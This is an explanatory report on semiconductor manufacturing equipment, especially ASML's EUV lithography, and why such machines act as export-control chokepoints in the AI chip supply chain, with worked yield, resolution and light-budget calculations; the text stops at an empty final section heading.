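# Chipmaking equipment and extreme ultraviolet lithography as chokepoints in the AI supply chain

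## How chips are made and what makes a machine a chokepoint

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that builds electronic circuits on discs of silicon. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). The Dutch company ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines, according to TechInsights' industry ranking *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The factories that make the leading AI processors depend on EUV machines and also hold hundreds of other machines, most of them from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. The governments of these three countries restrict the sale of some of this equipment to China to limit the chips that China can make.

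A machine that gives its suppliers this kind of power is called a chokepoint. Whether a machine qualifies depends on what it does in the factory and how hard it would be to do without.

### One layer at a time

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc that a supplier slices from a bar of nearly pure silicon and polishes. Most wafers are 300 millimeters across. The fab covers each wafer with a grid of identical circuits. Each rectangle in the grid is a die, which a saw later cuts free. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of dies, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an ASML guide (Li, 2023).

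The circuits are built in layers. The bottom layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the layers above form the wires that connect them. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how a single layer is made. A deposition tool first lays a thin film over the whole wafer. The film might be metal, to carry current, or an insulator, to keep wires apart. Another machine, the track, then coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and spins the wafer to spread it evenly.

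The wafer then enters the lithography machine, or scanner. Light picks up the layer's pattern from a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that works somewhat like a photographic negative. The scanner's optics then shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. One exposure covers only a small part of the wafer, so, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this to form a grid across the wafer.

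Light changes the chemistry of the resist, and with the more common "positive" kind, the exposed areas become soluble. Back in the track, a developer liquid washes them away and leaves a stencil. Etching tools cut the film through the stencil's openings, either with reactive gases (dry etching) or in a chemical bath (wet etching). Sometimes the fab instead fires charged atoms through the openings, a step called ion implantation, to set how well the silicon underneath conducts. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, and a polishing machine flattens the surface. Before the fab adds the next film, inspection tools detect defects and measure overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern lines up with the one beneath it.

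A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must all align to within nanometers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. ASML counts hundreds of steps and Li counts thousands, over three to four months; the counts vary with what is treated as a step. The essay *Semiconductor Fabs I* puts the number of machines in one fab at hundreds to thousands. The machines stand in rooms where a cubic meter of air may hold no more than ten dust particles, none larger than 200 nanometers. ASML's figure for a clean, modern hospital is about 10,000.

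All this care goes into yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Small faults compound. If a chip went through a thousand steps and each step spared 99.9 percent of chips, only about 37 percent would survive them all; at 99.99 percent, about 90 percent would. Size matters too. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random, which gives

yield = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one such defect for every ten square centimeters, a phone chip of one square centimeter would work about 90 percent of the time, and an AI processor of eight square centimeters about 45 percent. (Makers rescue many flawed processors by switching off the damaged parts.) The usual measure of a fab's size, wafer starts per month, ignores both yield and die size, as the OECD's *The chip landscape* explains, so two fabs with the same capacity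 on paper can deliver very different numbers of good chips.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". Until the late 1990s the number roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate, according to WikiChip, a reference site. Since about the 22 or 28 nm generation it has matched no measurable structure, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that the finest wires at the "3 nm" node would repeat every 24 nanometers. The labels are also inconsistent between companies. WikiChip treats Intel's 10 nm process as comparable to other makers' 7 nm. Within one company, though, a smaller number normally means a denser chip, and the labels remain in general use.

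### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package of several chips from different kinds of factory. The processor, which may consist of more than one die, does the arithmetic. Nvidia designs the processors for its accelerators but owns no chip factories, or fabs, so it pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. The most important foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which the industry listing *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026) places at the 3 nm node.

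Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor. Each stack consists of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with vertical wires running through them. HBM comes from memory fabs, which name their generations differently. *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026) lists SK Hynix of South Korea as in volume production at "1b" and starting up "1c". A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a base of fine wiring and attaches the assembly to a substrate, a kind of small circuit board.

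The processor needs the finest patterns, but only on some layers. ASML intends its EUV machines for the critical layers, which have the smallest features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 or 248 nanometers, print the coarser layers, so even the most advanced processors are made with both kinds of machine. The newest DRAM uses EUV for a few layers. Packaging uses much wider lines. The chips that regulate an accelerator's power supply are simpler still, and ASML's *The popularity of maturity* lists power regulation among the uses of chips that older DUV machines can print.

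Supply can be short even where patterns are coarse. *Fab Tracker April 2026* describes advanced packaging as limited by capacity, and SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) identifies substrates as another bottleneck, although substrate prices in Taiwan were well below their 2022 peak. A shortage differs from a chokepoint because it eases as suppliers build more plants, and while it lasts, it can hold back buyers worldwide without giving one country power over another.

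### Four tests

Khan and colleagues use "chokepoint" for items that advanced chip production requires, that only the United States and its allies produce, and that China makes poorly or not at all. A chokepoint in this sense is always relative to a particular country, so a Japanese machine is not a chokepoint for Japan. The definition does not cover how long China's weakness would last, which may be the most important thing for a government to know when it is considering withholding a machine.

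A stricter usage asks whether production can go on without the machine, how few suppliers make it, whether some other machine could do the same job, and how many years a newcomer would need to copy it. (The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, contains a legal test of its own.)

Whether a chipmaker needs a particular machine depends on which chips it makes. A fab that makes power-regulating chips has no use for an EUV scanner, and a country that wanted only such chips would lose nothing without one.

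Concentration is the easiest of the four to measure, so people are tempted to use it as a proxy for the rest. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its map of the chip supply chain, an input gets the darkest shade when firms from one country hold more than 75 percent of the market. The map assigns firms to countries by the headquarters of the parent company, so it does not show where the machines are built. Even a very high share can matter little. In 2019 the United States was the only producer of the laser systems that mark wafers with identifying codes, but the world market was just $500,000, and Khan and colleagues judged that other countries, including China, could readily develop the technology.

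Estimating whether a machine has substitutes and how long it would take to copy requires engineering judgment, which sales figures can only partly check. In a later analysis of the equipment market, CSET describes polishing machines as critical to chipmaking but less complex than other fabrication tools. Chinese firms' share of that market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023. In lithography, the most complex class of equipment, their share hardly changed between 2019 and 2024. CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation, so the lithography figure doesn't prove that Chinese laboratories made no progress. Still, this contrast is what we would expect if how long a lead lasts depends more on how difficult the machine is to make than on its makers' market share.

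### An EUV scanner and a wafer handler

For a country that wants to mass-produce the most advanced processors, an EUV scanner passes all four tests. Khan and colleagues held that fabs need it for mass production at 5 nm. The boundary is somewhat blurred because fabs can repeat steps on the same layer with immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, to make finer patterns than a single exposure allows. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* cites wide reporting that DUV machines enabled the Chinese foundry SMIC to develop 7 nm chips. Each extra step, however, adds to the risk of ruining the chip.

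Other methods can match a scanner's detail but not its output. Electron-beam machines draw patterns about as fine, but they work without a mask and must trace each pattern anew, which is far too slow for mass production. Fabs value them mostly for making masks. Nanoimprint lithography stamps its pattern from a template and could in theory run at high volume, but Khan and colleagues reported in 2021 that its yields were too low and its defects too numerous to compete.

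An EUV scanner is very hard to copy. It has about 100,000 parts and 2 kilometers of hosing, and very few suppliers make some of the most demanding parts. DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?*, which reports work by the market research firm Yole Group, lists EUV optics and light sources among the subsystems with highly concentrated supply. Copying the scanner would therefore mean reproducing several industries. Even simpler machines have been slow to develop. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese scanner maker, planned to introduce an immersion DUV machine for the 28 nm node by 2021 or 2022. According to CSET's figures for 2024, the company had reached 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, which use 365-nanometer light to make old kinds of chips.

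A wafer handler stores wafers and carries them from one machine to the next. No advanced fab could run without handlers, because people cannot carry wafers through hundreds of steps quickly and cleanly enough. Handlers are also a sizable business, with $1.3 billion in sales in 2019, compared with $3.1 billion for EUV scanners. Lin puts Japan's share of the market at 88 percent, using data from around 2021. That is above the Observatory's 75 percent threshold, so by market share alone, the handler looks like a chokepoint too.

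Khan and colleagues count handling systems among China's chokepoints because of their value, but their detailed discussion says it is unclear whether handlers are an important one, since they are less complex than other equipment and China may eventually produce them. That doubt seems better founded than the chokepoint label. Lin lists the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China as producers besides Japan. Digital Today reports that SEMES, a South Korean maker, had shipped 10,000 overhead carriers by 2024. By 2025 several Chinese firms were selling wafer-transfer equipment to domestic fabs, although a Japanese company still led that market.

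If Japan stopped exporting handlers, Chinese fabs could buy other equipment elsewhere. They would lose time, and probably some wafers, while fitting the replacements, which might well run worse for a while. By contrast, a fab that cannot get EUV scanners from ASML has no other supplier.

### The main classes of machine

The table ranks countries by the sales of firms headquartered there. The rows on lithography, deposition, dry etching and polishing use CSET's figures for 2024. The rows on tracks, wet etching, implanters and handlers use older data from Lin and from Khan and colleagues, and the inspection row relies on the market analyst Castellano.

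| Class of machine | What it does | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the mask's pattern onto the resist | Netherlands (alone in EUV), then Japan |
| Resist tracks | Coat the wafer with resist, bake it and develop it | Japan |
| Deposition | Adds thin films of material | United States, then Japan and the Netherlands |
| Dry etching | Cuts the pattern into the film with gases | United States, then Japan |
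| Wet etching and cleaning | Removes material and residue with liquids | Japan, then the United States |
| Ion implantation | Embeds charged atoms to set how silicon conducts | United States |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer before the next layer | United States |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks sizes and overlay | United States |
| Wafer handling | Stores wafers and moves them between machines | Japan |

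## Why wavelength limits circuit size, and how older machines get around it

Light spreads out when it passes through fine openings, an effect called diffraction. The finer the pattern on the mask, the more widely the light spreads, and the scanner's optics have to catch enough of it to rebuild the pattern on the wafer. The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

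half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Pitch is the width of one line plus the gap next to it, so half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It equals n × sin θ, where n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, and θ is half the angle of the cone. k1 covers everything else that affects resolution, including the resist and, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains, the way the light strikes the mask.

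Engineers can lower k1 with better processes, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. The limit follows from how a row of evenly spaced lines splits light into beams. The sines of neighboring beams' angles differ by λ/pitch, and the lens must collect at least two beams, because one alone lights the wafer evenly and prints no lines. The sines can differ by at most 2 × NA, when the incoming light is tilted so that two neighboring beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. The smallest pitch is therefore λ/(2 × NA), and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × λ/NA.

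Igor Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, a set of ASML slides, gives 0.3 to 0.4 as the typical range for k1. The formula then yields these half-pitches:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | k1 = 0.25 (limit) | k1 = 0.3 | k1 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 43 nm | 57 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 12 nm | 16 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 7 nm | 10 nm |

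ASML rates its EUV machines at 13 nm and its High-NA machines at 8 nm, both equivalent to a k1 of a little over 0.3. Immersion DUV, after many years of refinement, reaches about 38 nm, or a k1 of 0.27. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but its lines are only about three and a half times finer at the same k1, because EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light.

DUV had little room left to improve. In air, n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1, and dry scanners had reached about 0.9, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In water, n is about 1.44 at this wavelength. Putting water under the lens raised NA by 45 percent, according to *High-NA EUVL* from imec, a Belgian research center for chip technology. Even a perfect lens in water could not exceed an NA of 1.44, only 7 percent above today's 1.35. Chipmakers who wanted much finer lines needed either a new wavelength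 or more than one exposure per layer.

### What a larger aperture costs

Resolution is of little use if the image is sharp only at a height where there is no resist. A second formula gives the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k2 × λ / NA²

Here k2 is another factor that depends on the process. Halving the wavelength halves both the half-pitch and the depth of focus. Doubling NA also halves the half-pitch, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 makes lines 1.67 times finer and the depth of focus 2.8 times shallower, if k2 stays the same. Imec's simulations predicted that the depth of focus would shrink by a factor of two to three.

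The fab therefore has to keep the wafer extremely flat and use very thin resist. For 8 nm lines, imec wants a film under 20 nm thick, partly for focus and partly because tall, narrow lines of resist fall over. But thinner films tended to give rougher lines in its experiments, and they leave less material to protect the layer underneath during etching. Imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, published in February 2026, still lists depth of focus as an unsolved problem.

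ASML's High-NA optics also halve the area that one exposure covers. The usual field is 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, so an 800-square-millimeter AI processor fits in a full field but not in half of one. To make it with High-NA, its maker has to print it in two parts and stitch them together, or divide the design into smaller dies. Intel has nonetheless put High-NA machines into production for selected layers of its 18A node, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026). The companies say overlay and throughput meet Intel's expectations.

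### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

The Rayleigh criterion limits how dense a pattern a single exposure can print. A fab can exceed that limit by building up the pattern from several exposures, or by depositing and etching films after an exposure to make the pattern denser. Both methods are called multiple patterning.

Wires at a pitch of 64 nm are too close together to print in one immersion exposure. Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) splits them between two masks, with every other wire on each, so that each mask has a pitch of 128 nm, which one exposure can easily print. The fab first covers the layer with a hard mask, a film that withstands etching. It coats the hard mask with resist, exposes the first mask and etches the openings into the hard mask. Then it strips the resist, applies a new coat, exposes the second mask so that its lines fall between the existing ones, and etches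 again. The hard mask now holds the full pattern, and one more etch transfers it to the film below. A third or fourth mask allows the wires to be even closer together.

The method's weakness is alignment. If the wires and the gaps between them are meant to be 32 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm too far left, the gaps alternate between 29 and 35 nm. Wires that are too close may short-circuit, and even if they don't, their electrical behavior changes.

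Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this error by using only one exposure to make the lines. The fab first prints sacrificial lines, called cores or mandrels, at a pitch of, say, 80 nm. A deposition tool then coats the cores and the ground between them with an even film. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the cores. When the fab removes the cores, two thin walls, called spacers, remain for each one, and the pitch is now 40 nm. The film's thickness sets the width of the spacers, and deposition tools can control that thickness much more precisely than a scanner can align a second exposure.

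Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the procedure, using the first spacers as cores for a second set. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* (2017) describes the process for a metal layer with a 32 nm pitch. An immersion scanner prints cores at four times that pitch. The fab deposits a film, etches it and removes the cores, then repeats all three steps. A core that is slightly too wide or too narrow leaves unequal gaps between the final lines.

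Spacers form long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start. The fab must add block or cut masks, which interrupt the lines at chosen places. These interruptions are small, and many are too close together to fit on one immersion mask. In imec's example, the all-immersion version needed three block masks in addition to the exposure for the cores, while a single EUV exposure could print all the blocks.

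A DUV scanner can define lines at the pitch of a 5 nm-class process with one exposure. Most of the exposures are used to cut those lines into segments.

### Counting the steps

Several organizations have compared the same kind of layer or chip with and without EUV. In *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, Martin van den Brink (2014) counted lithography steps for the critical layers only. He was ASML's chief technology officer, so this was a seller's forecast. His "7 nm" node had a metal pitch of 32 nm, close to that of the node foundries later sold as 5 nm.

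In 2019, TSMC published a bar graph of total mask counts without numbers. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars and converted them to mask counts by assuming about 60 masks for the 16 nm node. Imec (2018) estimated the number of process steps for a metal layer with a 32 nm pitch, counting deposition and etching as well as exposures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* (2019) gives the number of exposures per layer, and its 5 nm figures come from an ASML product manager.

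| What the source counted | Without EUV | With EUV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography steps, critical layers, "7 nm" | 34 | 9 | van den Brink |
| Overlay measurements, same layers | 59–65 | 12 | van den Brink |
| Masks for a whole 5 nm chip | about 115 | about 81 | WikiChip Fuse |
| Process steps, one 5 nm-class metal layer | 100% | about 40% (EUV for blocks only) or 20% (one EUV exposure) | imec |
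| Exposures, one critical metal layer at 7 nm | 3 | 1 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Exposures, one critical metal layer at 5 nm | 6–8 | 2 | Semiconductor Engineering |

Estimates of how many immersion exposures one EUV exposure replaces at 5 nm differ somewhat. Dick James, writing in *Semiconductor Digest*, thought that TSMC's finest metal layer took one EUV exposure and would otherwise have needed SAQP or three litho-etch rounds, plus a couple of cut masks, for a total of three to five immersion exposures. TSMC wrote in its paper that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, but its presenter told the audience more than three, as SemiWiki reported. The mask counts fit the paper's figure reasonably well. If each EUV mask replaces four others, it saves three, so about eleven EUV masks would account for the difference of 34, and TSMC said it used more than ten.

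Chipmakers did not need EUV at every node where ASML had hoped to sell it. TSMC's first 7 nm process used only DUV, with about 87 masks, just nine more than its 10 nm process. Using DUV alone at 5 nm would have required a much larger increase in masks.

### What each extra step does

For the 5 nm-class example, imec calculated that using EUV for blocks and vias (the vertical connections between layers) would lower the cost of a wafer by 20 percent, and that single EUV exposures for the critical lines would save a further 3 percent. An all-DUV wafer would therefore cost about 30 percent more than one that used EUV wherever it could. The difference is much smaller than an 80 percent cut in process steps might suggest, because EUV exposures are expensive and most of the wafer's other layers stay the same. Still, imec (2017) called the all-immersion route "cost-prohibitive", which may well be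 true for a foundry whose competitors have EUV.

Imec develops EUV processes with ASML, so its estimates deserve some caution. Fred Chen takes the opposite view in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*. For a layout that would need either five DUV masks or three DUV masks and one EUV mask, he prefers the five DUV masks for their cost, throughput and availability.

Which side is right depends largely on how many DUV exposures one EUV exposure replaces. Van den Brink's roadmap included immersion scanners that would process more than 275 wafers an hour. At 275, one scanner would finish about 92 wafers an hour for a layer that needs three passes, and about 46 for a layer that needs six. An EUV scanner in 2019 processed about 105 an hour at a moderate dose (the light energy that falls on each unit of area), according to Semiconductor Engineering. By this crude measure,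 DUV is faster at two passes and EUV is faster at three or more. DUV is therefore faster under Chen's trade of two additional DUV masks for one EUV mask, but much slower when four or more DUV exposures replace one EUV exposure, even before adding the time for depositing and etching.

Those extra steps also delay the wafer. Imec estimated that simpler EUV processing saves days or weeks for each lot, the batch of wafers that moves through a fab together. The delay matters little to a customer with a standing order, but it matters more while a process is new, because engineers have to run lot after lot to find out why chips are failing, and each experiment takes longer.

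Misalignment also becomes harder to control. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* describes how the difficulties build up as fabs split wires among more masks. According to Fomenkov, the typical budget for all edge-position errors shrinks from 9–13 nm at the 7 nm node to 7–9 nm at 5 nm and 5–7 nm at 3 nm. That budget has to cover overlay error, variations in line width, and random roughness. SADP and SAQP protect the spacing of the lines, but every cut still has to land on the right line without cutting into the one next to it.

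Designers also have less freedom when a layer consists of parallel lines, because a wire cannot turn a corner to reach the next line. It has to go up through a via to another layer and come back down, which lengthens the path and can add masks. Van den Brink estimated that restricting a 10 nm design to lines in one direction made the die 15 percent larger. Chipmakers had accepted such layouts for years to keep using DUV, and their design teams had learned to work with them, so an experienced firm has already made part of the adjustment.

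### A large AI die at two defect densities

Extra steps give defects more chances to occur. The yield model from the previous section, Y = e^(−AD), shows how much this can matter for the same 8-square-centimeter AI processor, about 64 of which fit on a wafer. Suppose a process with EUV leaves D = 0.10 fatal defects per square centimeter, as before, and defects rise in proportion to the number of masks. Going from 81 masks to 115 would then raise D to about 0.14.

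With EUV: Y = e^(−8 × 0.10) = e^(−0.80) ≈ 45 percent, or 29 good dies per wafer.

Without EUV: Y = e^(−8 × 0.14) = e^(−1.12) ≈ 33 percent, or 21 good dies per wafer.

Each good die would cost about 38 percent more even if the wafers cost the same. If the wafers also cost 30 percent more, each good die would cost about 1.8 times as much. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter, yield would fall only from 90 to 87 percent, and the cost of each good die would rise by about 35 percent, nearly all of it from the wafer.

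The densities are illustrative, and the assumption that all masks add equal risk is crude, since a block mask with tight alignment is probably riskier than a coarse layer near the top of the chip. EUV also introduces its own defects. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose delivers far fewer photons, and chance variations in where they land can break a line or close a hole. Imec found that higher doses reduced these failures, but they also slow the scanner. A fab can therefore lose some of the yield it gains by using fewer masks.

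### How far DUV can go

If one immersion exposure reaches a pitch of 76 nm, SADP brings it to 38 nm and SAQP to 19 nm, which is small enough for most of the patterns advanced chips need. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* lists metal pitches of 24 to 32 nm for the 7 and 5 nm nodes, and pitches of 18 to 28 nm for fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors. SAQP can even reach the 24 nm wire pitch that the industry projected for "3 nm". A third round of spacers would in principle halve the pitch again.

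Diffraction therefore doesn't set a firm boundary at 7 nm or at 5 nm. *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2024) reports that TSMC showed two versions of a 5 nm cell in 2019, one patterned with EUV and one with DUV. A drawing of a cell doesn't show that a factory could make it with good yields, however. SemiWiki describes a 2023 publication in which Chinese groups considered using six masks for a single layer at 5 nm, which gives an idea of the effort. ASML's product manager had called six to eight exposures "not at all workable", but he was speaking to customers who could buy an EUV machine instead.

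Placement accuracy eventually sets the physical limit on what DUV can make. Cuts and vias must hit lines that get narrower with each node, and adding exposures does not reduce a scanner's overlay error. Well before that point, costlier wafers, slower learning and lower yield make DUV a poor choice for anyone who has an alternative.

EUV users now face the same choice between more exposures and a better machine. For future logic nodes with metal pitches of 20 nm or less, imec expects ordinary EUV to need three or four masks where High-NA needs one. For its 14A node, Intel compared one High-NA exposure with three ordinary EUV exposures, and SemiAnalysis puts the three-exposure method at more than 40 process steps. Intel has kept that method as a fallback, with the same yield and design rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node*. Intel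 says it prefers High-NA because it costs less.

A company that cannot buy EUV machines, or a government willing to cover its losses, may accept costs that TSMC and Intel would not. But every additional exposure uses scanner time, which also limits how many chips a fab can make. TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 masks, and an all-DUV version would need 115. If eleven of the 81 masks use EUV and the other 70 use DUV, the same DUV scanners could process only about 60 percent as many wafers with the all-DUV version, assuming every exposure takes equally long. With the yields in the example above, the fab would produce fewer than half as many working AI processors. To make up the difference, it would need more immersion scanners and more deposition and etching tools, and some of this equipment is also under export controls.

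## How an EUV machine works

Almost every material absorbs light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. A lens or a few millimeters of air will stop it. An EUV scanner therefore works in a near-vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, and the mask is also a mirror. No lamp produces this light at the power a fab needs, so the machine makes it by firing a laser at drops of molten tin.

### The light source

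*Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how ASML's light source works. A nozzle sends out a thin jet of liquid tin, which breaks into about 5 million small drops a second. These merge in flight, about a hundred at a time, into 50,000 larger droplets a second. Each is 20 to 30 micrometers across, less than half the width of a typical hair, and flies at 60 to 120 meters per second. Each droplet must be within about 2 micrometers of the right spot when a pulse arrives from a carbon dioxide laser on the floor below.

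The laser system hits each tin droplet twice. A droplet is much smaller than the focused laser beam, so most of a single strong pulse would miss it, and the dense tin would absorb the rest in a thin layer at its surface. A weaker pre-pulse first spreads the droplet into a disc or thin cloud about as wide as the beam. The main pulse then heats this target into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The free electrons collide with the tin ions, which give off light that peaks at 13.5 nanometers. A poorly aimed pre-pulse can tilt the flattened droplet, which can then reflect laser light back into the laser and disturb it, according to *Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018).

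Most of the laser's energy never becomes usable EUV light. In ASML's first customer machines, around 2011, about 0.8 percent of the laser energy that hit the tin came out as usable EUV, and the source delivered 10 watts. A better laser raised the share to only about 1 percent, and adding the pre-pulse raised it to 2.5 percent. By early 2016, stronger main pulses and better-shaped targets had raised it past 5 percent, and a development source had held 210 watts for an hour.

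### The collector mirror

The plasma emits light in all directions, and a bowl-shaped mirror called the collector catches about two-fifths of it. The mirror's surface is part of an ellipsoid, which has two focal points. The plasma is at one, so the reflected light converges at the other, where a small opening leads into the scanner.

This mirror faces 50,000 small explosions of tin a second. Fast ions can damage its coating, and a film of tin would soon dull it. The main defense is a thin flow of hydrogen, which slows the ions and carries away heat. The plasma also splits some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which clean the mirror by turning tin into a gas, stannane:

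Sn + 4H → SnH₄

Pumps then have to remove the stannane quickly, because it can break down when it touches tin and leave a fresh deposit. More hydrogen would protect the mirror better but absorb more EUV light. Engineers typically accept losing up to 20 to 30 percent of the light.

Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors that had lasted more than 100 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 23 days of continuous firing. The industry's early target for the most critical parts of the source was 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years.

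### Mirrors accurate to the width of an atom

An ordinary metal mirror reflects almost no EUV light that strikes it head-on. The scanner's mirrors are instead coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary between layers reflects a little. Each pair of layers is about 7 nanometers thick, or half a wavelength. Light reflected from the next pair down therefore travels one extra wavelength and returns in step with the light reflected above it. Together, these small reflections add up to nearly 70 percent, but only within a band of wavelengths about 2 percent wide. The mirrors absorb most of the plasma's other light, but they also reflect some longer wavelengths, which can heat the optics or blur the pattern.

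The mirrors' shape has to be extremely accurate. A common rule says that an optical system is close to perfect if its total wavefront error, the typical distance by which light arrives ahead or behind, is below one-fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV that is just under 1 nanometer. A bump of height h on a mirror changes the light's path by 2h, and the six mirrors that project the mask's pattern onto the wafer each add their own errors. If those errors are independent, they combine as

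√6 × 2h < 0.96 nm, so h < 0.2 nm

That is about the width of one atom, over a mirror tens of centimeters across, and lithography needs even smaller errors than this rule allows. The same rule would allow errors 14 times larger at a wavelength of 193 nanometers.

### From 20,000 watts to less than one

The 2017 estimates give a light budget for a 200-watt source:

| Point in the machine | Power |
|---|---|
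| Laser light hitting the tin | 20,000 W |
| Usable EUV light from the plasma (5%) | 1,000 W |
| Entering the scanner, after losses at the collector and in the hydrogen | 200 W |
| After ten reflections at 67% each | 3.6 W |
| Needed at the wafer for 100 wafers an hour | about 0.55 W |

If each mirror reflects 67 percent of the light, 1.8 percent remains after ten reflections (0.67¹⁰). At 70 percent each, 2.8 percent would remain. Raising every mirror's reflectivity from 67 to 68 percent would put 16 percent more light on the wafer.

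The final drop, from 3.6 watts to 0.55, is larger than ten mirrors would cause at peak reflectivity. The mirrors reflect less at wavelengths slightly off the peak, and the beam-shaping optics probably also lose some light.

The power that remains determines how fast the machine can print:

time per wafer = (dose × exposed area) / (power at the wafer) + overhead

The overhead is the time spent moving between exposures and changing wafers. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 36 seconds. The 2017 estimates assume that the light is on for 60 percent of that time, or 21.6 seconds, which leaves 14.4 seconds of overhead. Doubling the source's power would cut the exposure time to 10.8 seconds, and the scanner would process 143 wafers an hour. With a 10-watt source, it would process about eight.

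According to Paul van Gerven's *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (2025), slow development of the light source was by far the main reason fabs adopted EUV almost a decade after the intended date of around 2010. The first production source delivered about 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour, which Samsung and TSMC found satisfactory in 2018.

### The mask and its pellicle

An EUV mask is a glass plate that barely expands when it warms. It has the same kind of reflective coating as the machine's mirrors, with the circuit pattern on top in a material that absorbs EUV. Because the light arrives and leaves on the same side, it strikes the mask about 6 degrees from perpendicular. At this angle, the absorber's edges cast slight shadows, which mask designers have to correct for.

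A flaw on the mask repeats in every exposure. When a processor is so large that only one fits in each exposure, a single flaw can ruin every processor on the wafer. Some flaws lie under the mask's mirror coating, where cleaning can't reach them, and a bump there only a few nanometers high can distort the reflection.

A pellicle, a very thin membrane stretched a short distance from the mask, catches dust where it is too far out of focus to print. DUV pellicles can be fairly thick, but an EUV pellicle has to be only tens of nanometers thick and still survive the heat. The light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back, so a pellicle that transmits 90 percent of the light on each pass leaves 81 percent. A fab that works without a pellicle gets more wafers from the same light source, but it has to check its masks more often and may print a defect many times before finding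 it.

### Too few photons

Light arrives in separate packets, photons, and the energy of each one depends on the wavelength:

E = hc / λ ≈ 1,240 / λ

h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light, λ is the wavelength in nanometers and E is the photon's energy in electronvolts. A DUV photon carries 6.4 electronvolts and an EUV photon carries 92, which is the 14-fold difference noted earlier. The table compares photon counts at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, assuming for illustration that the resist absorbs a fifth of the photons in both cases.

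| | DUV, 193 nm | EUV, 13.5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Photons arriving per square nanometer | 290 | 20 |
| Photons absorbed in a patch 5 nm square | about 1,460 | about 100 |
| Typical random variation (1/√N) | 2.6% | 10% |
| Shortfall in the worst patch out of a billion | about 15% | about 54% |

The last row matters most because a large processor has tens of billions of transistors. A patch that gets half its intended light may not dissolve when it should, which can close a hole or leave a bridge between two wires. One that happens to get too much light may dissolve when it shouldn't and cut a line. In real resists, each absorbed photon releases electrons that cause reactions a few nanometers away. This partly averages out the differences between neighboring patches, but it also blurs the edges of the pattern.

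A higher dose of light reduces random variation but slows the machine. The variation falls with the square root of the number of photons, so halving it takes four times the dose and, with the same light source, four times the exposure time. A fab with a stronger source can use the extra light to reduce defects instead of raising output. Resists that contain metal also help, because they absorb more of the light, and they don't slow the machine.

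### Moving the mask and the wafer

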